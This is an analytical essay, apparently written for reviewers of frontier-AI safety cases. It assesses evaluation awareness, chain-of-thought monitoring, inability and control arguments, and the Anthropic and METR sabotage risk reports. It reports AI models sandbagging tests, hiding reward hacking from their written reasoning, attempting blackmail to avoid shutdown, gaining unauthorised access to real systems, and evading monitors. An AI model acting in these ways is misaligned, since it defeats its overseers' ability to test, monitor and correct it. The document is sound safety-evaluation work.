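Deliberate underperformance usually requires evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This awareness matters more when it is consistent. Suppose a model could break out half the time but recognises the test and holds back in 80% of trials. It would still succeed in 10% of trials, and the chance of it failing 60 in a row would be only 0.2%. If it recognises the test every time, perhaps because all the tasks share some artificial feature, it will fail all 60 and the developer will learn nothing. Evidence about whether the model failed to recognise the test in any trial is therefore more useful to a reviewer than its average rate of recognition.

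A reviewer can check whether the developer looked for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in each area of risk. The table of contents of Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon lists a section on them under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The chapters on cybersecurity and harmful manipulation have sections on elicitation but none with that title. Google may cover the subject elsewhere in those chapters, but it would be worth asking.

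Evaluators can look for test recognition or sandbagging by reading a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before answering, but this check is becoming less reliable. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, from September 2026, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing." OpenAI's Astra model can do more without writing any reasoning down, and it has more control over what it does write. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is therefore weaker evidence that the model didn't recognize one than it would have been for earlier models.

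Training can weaken the check further. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's longer report. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

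Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was becoming rarer when it was becoming more common. If a model never mentions hacking when it is not hacking, then at the start of training an honest solution was about 9 times (1/0.112) as likely as a hack to produce reasoning that did not mention hacking. By the end, this likelihood ratio had fallen to less than 3 (1/0.364). A clean transcript from the end of training would have looked the same as one from the start, but it carried less than a third of the weight as evidence of honesty.

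OpenAI had warned of this in March 2025. In *CoT Monitoring*, its researchers found that a little training against a monitor that reads agents' reasoning could make the agents more capable and better aligned. Agents trained too much this way hid their intentions and still hacked at a significant rate. The researchers suggested that developers may have to avoid training against the reasoning and accept somewhat worse performance, because it is hard to tell when agents have begun to hide their intentions.

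Training pressure can make a model's reasoning harder to read even when it isn't aimed at bad behaviour. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* gives a framework for predicting which rewards will make reasoning unreadable. In one of its experiments, a model tracked coin flips, and a length penalty led it to use abbreviations that obscured what it was reasoning about. A reviewer should therefore ask about every reward and penalty that affected the reasoning, including those the developer added to save money. The reviewer should ask the same about any other test whose results the developer used in training.

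### What a record without accidents can show

Developers can also point out that a model has been in use for months without causing a disaster, and METR, an independent evaluator, has relied partly on public deployment of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much such a record is worth. For an observer with no prior knowledge of a system that has run for a time T without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is:

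T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and a 10% chance of another 9,000. For an even chance of another billion, the observer would need to have already seen a billion, which is about 115,000 years. Civil aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This target isn't excessive, because by Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying.

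Airliners nevertheless fly, with a good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the engineers have prior confidence in the system from the way they designed and checked it. If they are 95% confident that it has no critical faults, a period without failures makes it likely that the system will run for ten times as long again without one. Airlines also start with a few aircraft for a few months and use that record to justify flying more. But the prior confidence has to be strong. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an observer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, and is willing to test for a thousand, essentially has to believe before testing that the system meets that requirement.

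AI models accumulate operating hours much faster than aircraft do. A million copies of a model running at once log a billion hours in six weeks, which is a lot of evidence about failures that occur at random in ordinary use.

A clean record in deployment is much weaker evidence about scheming. Littlewood and Strigini warn that predictions hold only if the observed conditions are representative of future ones, and that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Months of public chat are therefore little evidence of how a model would behave with privileged access to its developer's own code. A model that was waiting for a better opportunity would also have a clean record so far. Copies of the model share the same training, so they would probably all be waiting, and a billion hours of use would then be closer to one observation than to a billion.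 A record without *known* accidents is weaker still if the model can conceal the damage.

Updates can also weaken test evidence. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempt to fix a program can introduce a new fault of any severity, and they see no way to regain confidence except to run the program again for a long time. AI developers often change a model between major releases. After a substantial change, the hours run on the old version are evidence about a similar system, and the reviewer has to judge how similar it is.

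A developer's record with earlier models is weaker for the same reason, and there are far fewer models than hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that we initially know nothing about and that has succeeded n times out of n. They give the probability that it will succeed the next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer has released five models without a catastrophe, this gives 6/7, or about 86%, for the sixth. Most people would start with more confidence than that, but they would need a basis for it other than the five releases. The formula assumes that every release has the same chance of going well, which is doubtful if the sixth model is much more capable than the others.

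## Judging an argument that the model is unable to cause harm

In 2024, the main reason to think a frontier model was safe to release was that it wasn't capable enough to do much damage. Developers seldom wrote this argument out, and mostly published test scores and left readers to infer it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote the argument out in full for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They presented the template as a proof of concept, and some of its assumptions no longer hold for newer models. It is still useful to reviewers because it shows every step of an inability argument.

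### The cyber template, step by step

The template's claim is that a particular model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it. Goemans and colleagues left "unacceptable" as a matter of judgement, because they thought a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than anyone could deliver. Slightly regrouped, the argument has six steps:

| Step | In the cyber example | Measured or argued |
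|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Someone with technical skills but no security expertise attacks critical national infrastructure with the model's help | Argued, from past attacks and expert advice |
| Capability needed | Raising that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | Argued |
| Proxy tasks | Two sets of hacking puzzles, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them | Scores measured, relevance argued |
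| Elicitation | Better prompts, added tools, extra training | Effort documented, sufficiency argued |
| Threshold | The score an apprentice would get | Measurable in trials with people, otherwise estimated |
| Safety margin | A threshold set below the point of real danger | Argued |

The threat model combines an attacker, a method and a target. Developers can't test every combination, so Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest" ones, which need the least skill. They reason that a model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is plausible for human hackers, who mostly learn the basics first, but a model might be poor at routine work and very good at finding flaws in code. A national cybersecurity agency can also help by checking the list of threats, since some methods of attack are secret.

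Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so for these the template relies on the developer to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when something new appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. These promises about the developer's conduct are not evidence that the model is unable to cause harm. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur before monitoring catches it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

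The capability step can fail by naming the wrong capability. The template measures whether the model makes an attacker more skilled, so a model that let an existing expert run a hundred attacks at once would pass, even though it could add a great deal of harm. Goemans and colleagues list attack volume as a subject for further research, along with autonomous attacks by AI systems, which they called speculative at the time.

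The proxy tasks are "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. They are easy to score, but somebody still has to show that the scores predict success against real targets. A developer could have people attempt both the puzzles and something more realistic, or ask experts to forecast how the model will do under new conditions and then check the forecasts. The choice of tasks deserves suspicion, because a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to pick tasks the model does badly on. A model with middling scores for finding and for exploiting vulnerabilities might also be able to combine those skills to carry out a whole attack.

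Under Goemans and colleagues' stopping rule for elicitation, testers keep improving the prompts, tools and training until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings little improvement. How hard they have to try depends on the attacker. A beginner will probably use the model unmodified, while a government may have a private collection of vulnerabilities to train it on. Training on examples of success is also the template's main check for sandbagging, because such training would make it hard for a model to keep failing deliberately. The check can miss a hidden ability if the examples are poorly suited to the model. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that this is still true of current models.

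The threshold needs a human baseline, because without one it is only an expert's estimate. Ideally, beginners and apprentices attempt the same puzzles with only an internet search to help them, and their scores show where one level ends and the next begins. Study volunteers don't have a criminal's motivation or time, so even a careful baseline may be inaccurate.

The safety margin is meant to cover much of the remaining doubt. Goemans and colleagues consider that outsiders may have better tools or better training data than the testers, and they respond to both possibilities with a "sufficiently conservative" threshold. They don't explain how to work out what is sufficient.

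Recent figures suggest that the margin would have to be large. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If a developer had set its threshold at ten hours, double the older model's horizon, Opus 4.6 would have exceeded it. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. For a reviewer to be confident that this model was below the threshold, the threshold would have had to be above 66 hours, more than five times the central estimate.

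Two further claims in the template have no support, as its authors acknowledge. They claim to have identified every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and every important reason why a test might understate a model's ability. The template also treats each claim as either true or false, though other researchers have since calculated confidence figures for it.

### How quickly the hacking results changed

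In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Digital Watch reports in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations.

Claims about a single named model can go out of date too. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one in 6. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. If a safety case referred only to "Claude Mythos Preview", a reviewer could not tell which version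 it covered.

AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

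AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Constantin counts 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

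The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The developer's cyber safeguards were also off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with either model. But an inability argument is supposed to hold without any safeguards, so turning them off is the right way to test it.

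Successes are easier to interpret than failures. A capable model can fail because of a bad prompt or deliberate underperformance, but neither could help an incapable model break into a network. Twelve successes out of twelve put the model's success rate on this test range above 78% with 95% confidence. They don't establish whether it would do as well against an alert company.

The jump from no successes to all successes also shows a weakness in relying on one very hard test. From GPT-5.6 Sol's results on Zero Energy alone, a reviewer could not have predicted that the next model would solve it. The security company Irregular tested both models on a broader set of challenges based on real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). The first figure would at least have shown a reviewer that the older model had some of the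 relevant ability. Test suites with a range of difficulty are therefore better for inability arguments than a single test that every model fails.

OpenAI's ratings changed in the same way. It rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". While Astra was still in preparation, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical. This wording correctly puts the burden of proof on showing that the model lacks the capability, and a developer that can't show this should plan as if the model has it. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch, and AISI considers its own results to support that rating for both Astra models.

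### Putting an expiry date on the claim

This refutes any broader claim about "our models" that a developer might have based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, but not the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol itself could not break into a hardened network. Even a claim about one unchanging model loses support as testers get better at eliciting its capabilities.

An inability claim should name the exact version of the model, give an end date, and list events that would end it sooner, such as a new release or a similar model passing one of the tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside four large developers, gives its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March, at the top. A developer that publishes the model's weights also has to look further ahead. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take an open-weight model offline,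 because others can copy and redistribute it.

How long the claim should last depends on how fast models are improving. Anthropic expects to publish its risk reports every three to six months. For hacking, six months looks too long, because only about seven months passed between the first success against AISI's weakly defended network and the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardened one. It would have been safer for the claim to expire at the next major release or after three months, whichever came first.

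### When a staff survey replaces the tests

Arguments that a model is unable to automate research have a different weakness. The concern is that a model might do research and development by itself and greatly speed up progress in AI or another dangerous field. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how Anthropic's argument worked. Opus 4.6 had already passed most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer show that it was incapable. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

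The lowest answer the staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". They would all have ticked that box whether they all thought the chance was 40% or all thought it was 1%. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is therefore 1, and surveying a thousand people would not have changed it. METR was therefore right to rate the coarse options a "significant" issue and the small sample only a "minor" one. It recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

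The wording also leaned towards a reassuring answer. The survey's title named ASL-4, the safety level Anthropic was deciding whether to rule out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could lead staff to understate what the model could do. Based on its own randomised trials with software developers, it also doubted that people are well calibrated about AI's effect on their work.

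Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been forecasting something different or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers, so any mistakes in the other direction stayed in the results.

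One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a negative one. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not answer. METR dropped this objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

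### A correct conclusion with inadequate support

The argument also had a weakness that better survey questions would not have fixed. Anthropic used AI research as an "early proxy" for research in other fields, reasoning that a model that couldn't automate AI research presumably couldn't automate biology or weapons research either. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of how well models do against experts in each field.

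Anthropic also tested for more capability than the threat requires. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not *fully* automate research. But research could still speed up enormously if a model ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction. As in the cyber template, the threshold has to specify the capability that the threat depends on.

Anthropic also made the claim more firmly in its report's executive summary than in the passage that METR reviewed. The passage describes Opus 4.6 as "not at (or very close to)" full automation, whereas the summary describes it as "far from" full automation. A model could fit the first description without fitting the second, so a board that read only the summary would have come away with the stronger claim.

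METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely for reasons outside Anthropic's original report. These included METR's own evaluations and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's original report alone.

The absence of such reports is fairly good evidence in this case. Many people had access to the model, and a scientist who had automated a whole field would have had every reason to publish. But this evidence wasn't available when Anthropic released the model. A reviewer should record whether the claim seems true separately from whether the developer's case supports it, because a developer that is right on weak evidence could use the same method for its next model and be wrong.

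### When the model may have crossed the threshold

By August 2026, the evidence that the model was unable to cause harm had weakened further. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes a new risk report in which Anthropic estimated that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer measured gains in capability.

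METR reviewed this report too, with access to a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. METR also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The two findings are compatible, because an early-warning threshold should be low enough that a model can cross it well before the risk becomes high. But anyone who accepts both findings needs a reason other than "the model is below the threshold" to think the risk is low.

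METR's companion assessment estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, though Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the central estimate as about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The speed of model improvement isn't the same as the speed of research, so the estimate doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's claim of "not yet twice as fast". But it does show how hard it is to tell whether a company has crossed such a threshold.

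Developers can also change the threshold a model is judged against. Anthropic's August report includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web reports that the weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic found that its models might provide significant uplift to such attackers but did not meet the new threshold, though they might well have met the old one. A developer can have good reasons to revise a threshold, but a reviewer should also apply the old wording and ask the developer to justify any difference in the result.

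### Running out of tests that models fail

An inability argument needs a test that the model fails. Once models pass nearly every task in a suite, the suite is saturated and can't show how much more they can do. The developer then has to find harder tasks or argue from other evidence, such as expert opinion or past trends.

METR (2026) had to do much of this when it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Its preliminary view of the model's ability to do AI research rested primarily on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. METR ran only a few tests itself, over ten business days. By November, its researchers were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that these abilities were also becoming more difficult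 to measure.

Harder tests help for a while, but they take time to make. AISI worked on Zero Energy for five months, and the first Astra models solved the resulting test. The test can still separate weaker models from stronger ones, but no longer supports a claim that the strongest models lack the ability.

### Which inability claims still deserve weight

Inability arguments still work for models well behind the frontier. If a stronger model passes a test and a weaker one fails under the same conditions, the reviewer knows that the test can be passed and that the testers can bring out the ability when a model has it. The Astra models' success therefore made GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy more informative. Until then, a fault in the range or the setup might have explained every model's failure.

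Inability arguments can also work for a frontier model when the claim is about a specific task, the tests are far from saturated, and the model falls short by a wide margin. The claim should cover a fixed version of the model for a short time. A measured physical limit, such as the capacity of a network link, can further support the claim.

An inability argument can no longer support the claim that the strongest models couldn't break into a hardened company network with their safeguards off. Nor can it support a general claim that they couldn't substantially speed up AI research. The claim that a model could not cause severe harm is even harder to defend, because the developer must have found every route to severe harm and shown that the model lacks an ability needed for each one. If GPT-6.2 Astra is safe for the public to use, the safeguards that AISI's test left out must be part of the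 reason.

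## Judging an argument that oversight or good behaviour will prevent harm

A developer that can no longer show that a model is incapable of serious harm has to argue that something else will prevent the harm. A control argument relies on safeguards and oversight, while a trustworthiness argument relies on the model's disposition. Most published cases use both.

A control argument has several links. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued roughly as follows about harm that staff could still reverse:

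1. A model trying to cause the harm would have to make several attempts.
2. Some of those attempts would happen where the company monitors its models.
3. The monitoring would detect at least one of them.
4. Staff would then act in time to prevent the worst.

The chance that monitoring catches at least one attempt depends heavily on how many there are. If it catches each attempt with 20% probability, independently of the others, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. If a single action is enough to cause the harm, the chance is only 20%. And if the monitoring has a blind spot that covers all ten attempts, it catches none of them.

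Developers who argue that a model is trustworthy have to show that it has no dangerous goals, including in situations nobody tested. They also have to show that their tests would have revealed such goals. They usually support the second claim by arguing that the model couldn't hide its goals, so the trustworthiness argument still depends on an inability claim.

Both arguments rely more on reasoning than an inability argument does. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by running many pumps, but sabotage by an AI model may be very rare, and the model may conceal it. Testers also can't give a model a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to simulate one.

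Anthropic (2025) describes one such imitation in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. The model came across documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. It leaked no data in any of 11 scenarios, each run ten times. If all 110 runs were independent, the leak rate in such scenarios is below 2.7% with 95% confidence. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to come out the same way, only the 11 scenarios count, and the bound rises to 24%. Neither bound rules out a handful of leaks, which Anthropic acknowledges could do outsized damage, so most of the reassurance has to come from reasons to think that a model like this wouldn't leak.

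### What a detection rate is worth

A developer can test a monitor by planting bad actions among harmless ones and counting how many of the planted ones it flags. If it flags 95 of 100, that result supports a claim about real sabotage only to the extent that the planted actions resemble real sabotage.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a test that would have failed this condition. METR briefly considered running Anthropic's monitors on MALT, its own dataset of model behaviours, but dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviours in MALT did not closely match the ones the monitors were meant to detect. Even a precise result would not have shown how well the monitors detect their intended targets. METR suggested using incidents that people had identified, or "model organisms", which are models deliberately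 trained to misbehave. Both seem better, though a collection of known incidents leaves out any that nobody noticed.

The number of past incidents a developer finds depends on how it searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found that incident in August while collecting material for METR.

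Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (about 2%). One person reading a transcript a minute would need more than 75 working years to read those, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is useful evidence, but finding four out of four known incidents only shows, with 95% confidence, that the search detects more than 47% of such incidents. Even that figure is generous, because Anthropic designed the search after finding the four incidents, and all four came from tests built by the same partner.

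### Why employees are a weak comparison

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind appealed to how well companies oversee their staff, but the reviewers found little evidence to support this. Even an excellent record of overseeing people would be weak evidence that companies can oversee AI agents well.

An AI agent works faster than an employee and can take hundreds of actions before a manager has read about the first. A fault that appears once in a million tasks might never show up in an employee's career, but a company running thousands of copies of a model could see it every week. The copies also make correlated errors because they share their training, whereas employees have different backgrounds and motives, so one will often notice what another has done. If a company uses the same model to write code and to review it, the reviewer may miss the same mistakes the writer missed.

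A human reviewer who has approved several hundred harmless changes in a row will probably tire and look less closely at the next one, and AI agents make such runs much longer. Fear of dismissal or prosecution also restrains employees, but there is little reason to expect it to restrain a model. In its pilot, Anthropic counted its leak investigations, which are meant to deter staff, as only weak protection against leaks by Opus 4.

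A developer has some advantages over its agents that no employer has over staff. It can record everything an agent does, put the same agent through the same situation a hundred times and often read its written reasoning. But a developer that wants credit for these advantages has to show that it uses them, and the human record doesn't show that.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 warns that Anthropic would consider serious harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with as little oversight as senior technical staff get.

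### The pilot report of October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk of sabotage from Opus 4 as very low but not completely negligible. "Sabotage" here means misaligned actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report avoids the term "safety case" because it describes the existing level of risk rather than arguing that the risk falls below a level set in advance. Readers therefore have to decide whether "very low" is low enough.

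Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, particularly those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or the evidence of its actions on complex tasks. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted between interactions, though it might still misbehave in rare, isolated situations.

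Anthropic then considered nine pathways to catastrophe and graded the support against each:

| Pathway | Model unlikely to try | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing poor safety research, many times over | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaving backdoors in code for later models | Moderate | Moderate |
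| Corrupting the training data of later models | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaking the company's secrets | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself elsewhere and operating independently | Moderate | Strong |
| Running without authorisation inside the company | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Strong | Moderate |

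This format lets a reviewer see at once where the case is weak. Anthropic graded monitoring as strong for only one pathway and never graded the model's good behaviour as weak, so the case relied more on trustworthiness than on control. Some pathways had further support, such as ordinary computer security. Anthropic was least able to rule out leaks, since a leak takes one simple action, but leaks were also the pathway furthest from direct catastrophe.

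Anthropic wrote that its findings on capability, its findings on alignment and its safeguards were all "load-bearing", but they were not independent. Anthropic trusted fairly simple monitoring because it expected a model as clumsy as Opus 4 to give itself away, and it trusted its alignment tests for much the same reason. Most of the conclusion therefore depended on the claim that Opus 4 could not hide what it was doing. A more capable successor would weaken all three kinds of support at once.

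In alignment tests that simulated extreme situations, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down, but it nearly always openly described what it was doing. Anthropic argued that if it were missing many well-hidden attempts, it should have seen some partly hidden ones. This argument is reasonable for a model of modest ability, but it would be much weaker for a model that could hide its attempts well every time.

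METR agreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the claim about unreliability and "mostly" agreed with the other two, but it still had three disagreements that it called significant:

- Opus 4 might hide a misaligned goal without ever reasoning about it in writing, especially if training had discouraged such reasoning. Anthropic had first told METR that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that it might not have been.
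- Opus 4 might recognise tests without any written reasoning, so Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out evaluation awareness.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting training data.

METR also gave less weight than Anthropic did to the trials with model organisms. Auditors had found the flaws that researchers planted, but those flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger. Finding them was weak evidence that the auditors would catch something rare or subtle.

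METR still agreed with the rating, largely because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. It also asked Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical enough that a change in it would change the conclusion. Anthropic partly did this by listing circumstances that would cast doubt on applying the report to a later model. These included an improvement in reasoning worth at least three months of progress at the early-2025 rate, and the use of a model in one of the risky settings where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing. More safety cases should include conditions like these, which an outsider could in principle check. By the time Anthropic published the pilot, it had released two models that the report did not cover, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

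### The Claude Opus 4.6 report of February 2026

By February, limited ability was a weaker reason for confidence. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. It kept the rating of "very low but not negligible" and rested it on four claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a verdict on each:

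| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals | Mostly agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the safeguards | Agree |

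"Coherent" means the model would pursue the goals consistently across many situations. The second claim is narrow because it covers only what Anthropic looked for and did not find. Its value as evidence depends on the third claim. Suppose a model without dangerous goals is certain to pass the assessment. If a model with such goals would pass 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 20, and passing is good evidence that a model lacks them. If it would pass half the time, the ratio is only 2. METR's "uncertain" means it didn't know whether the assessment could distinguish the two kinds of model.

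METR had doubts mainly because Anthropic had relied on artificial tests and staged temptations without analysing in depth how evaluation awareness affected the model's behaviour, and because the assessment had missed low-severity cases of misbehaviour, such as cheating on tasks. METR suspected that it had missed others too. METR separately objected that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities, beyond the staff survey discussed earlier.

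Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6, when told to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, did so much better than earlier models. It later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults. This is the right way to treat a mistake in a safety case, even when the correction favours the developer.

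The first claim rested heavily on Opus 4.5. People had used that model widely, including for important work, and Anthropic had seen no warning signs of coherent misaligned goals. Because Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability, Anthropic thought it was very unlikely to have such goals either. Anthropic acknowledged that this reasoning needs a close predecessor with a good record and cannot cover all future models. METR, which had seen private information about the changes in scale and training, thought they were too large for Opus 4.5's record to provide strong assurance.

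Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how far it might encourage a model to seek power. None of the environments it scored got above 18. The scan failed to run on the other 4%, which people then checked briefly. METR pointed out that misalignment could also come from other stages of training, including the initial training on large amounts of text.

METR nevertheless agreed with the overall rating. In its March summary, METR (2026) added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. That record is decent evidence against frequent, clumsy sabotage but, like any accident-free record, weak evidence against a model that hides what it does or waits to act.

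The incident that Anthropic found in August makes this record look a little weaker. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, before Anthropic published the report. It was in a test rather than in public use, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement. But it means a Claude model could break into a real organisation's systems without Anthropic noticing for about seven months.

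Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic assessed in April, was a much larger step up in ability, so the comparison with a close predecessor was less convincing. Anthropic's risk update reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. Earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing. Anthropic did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

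### The August 2026 report

The August report covered Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally. For the first time, Anthropic set the argument out as a formal risk model. It defined risk as the catastrophic harm to be expected from misalignment after safeguards have done their work. For each kind of misalignment that arises naturally and acts through one of the listed pathways, this gives:

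risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic divided misalignment into three kinds and supported the factors with verbal ratings:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Prevention by safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
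| Unknown, only in particular situations | Not rated separately | Low, after allowing for probability | Likely |

Separate claims cover deliberately engineered misalignment, whose risk Anthropic rated low, and the sufficiency of the eight pathways it considered.

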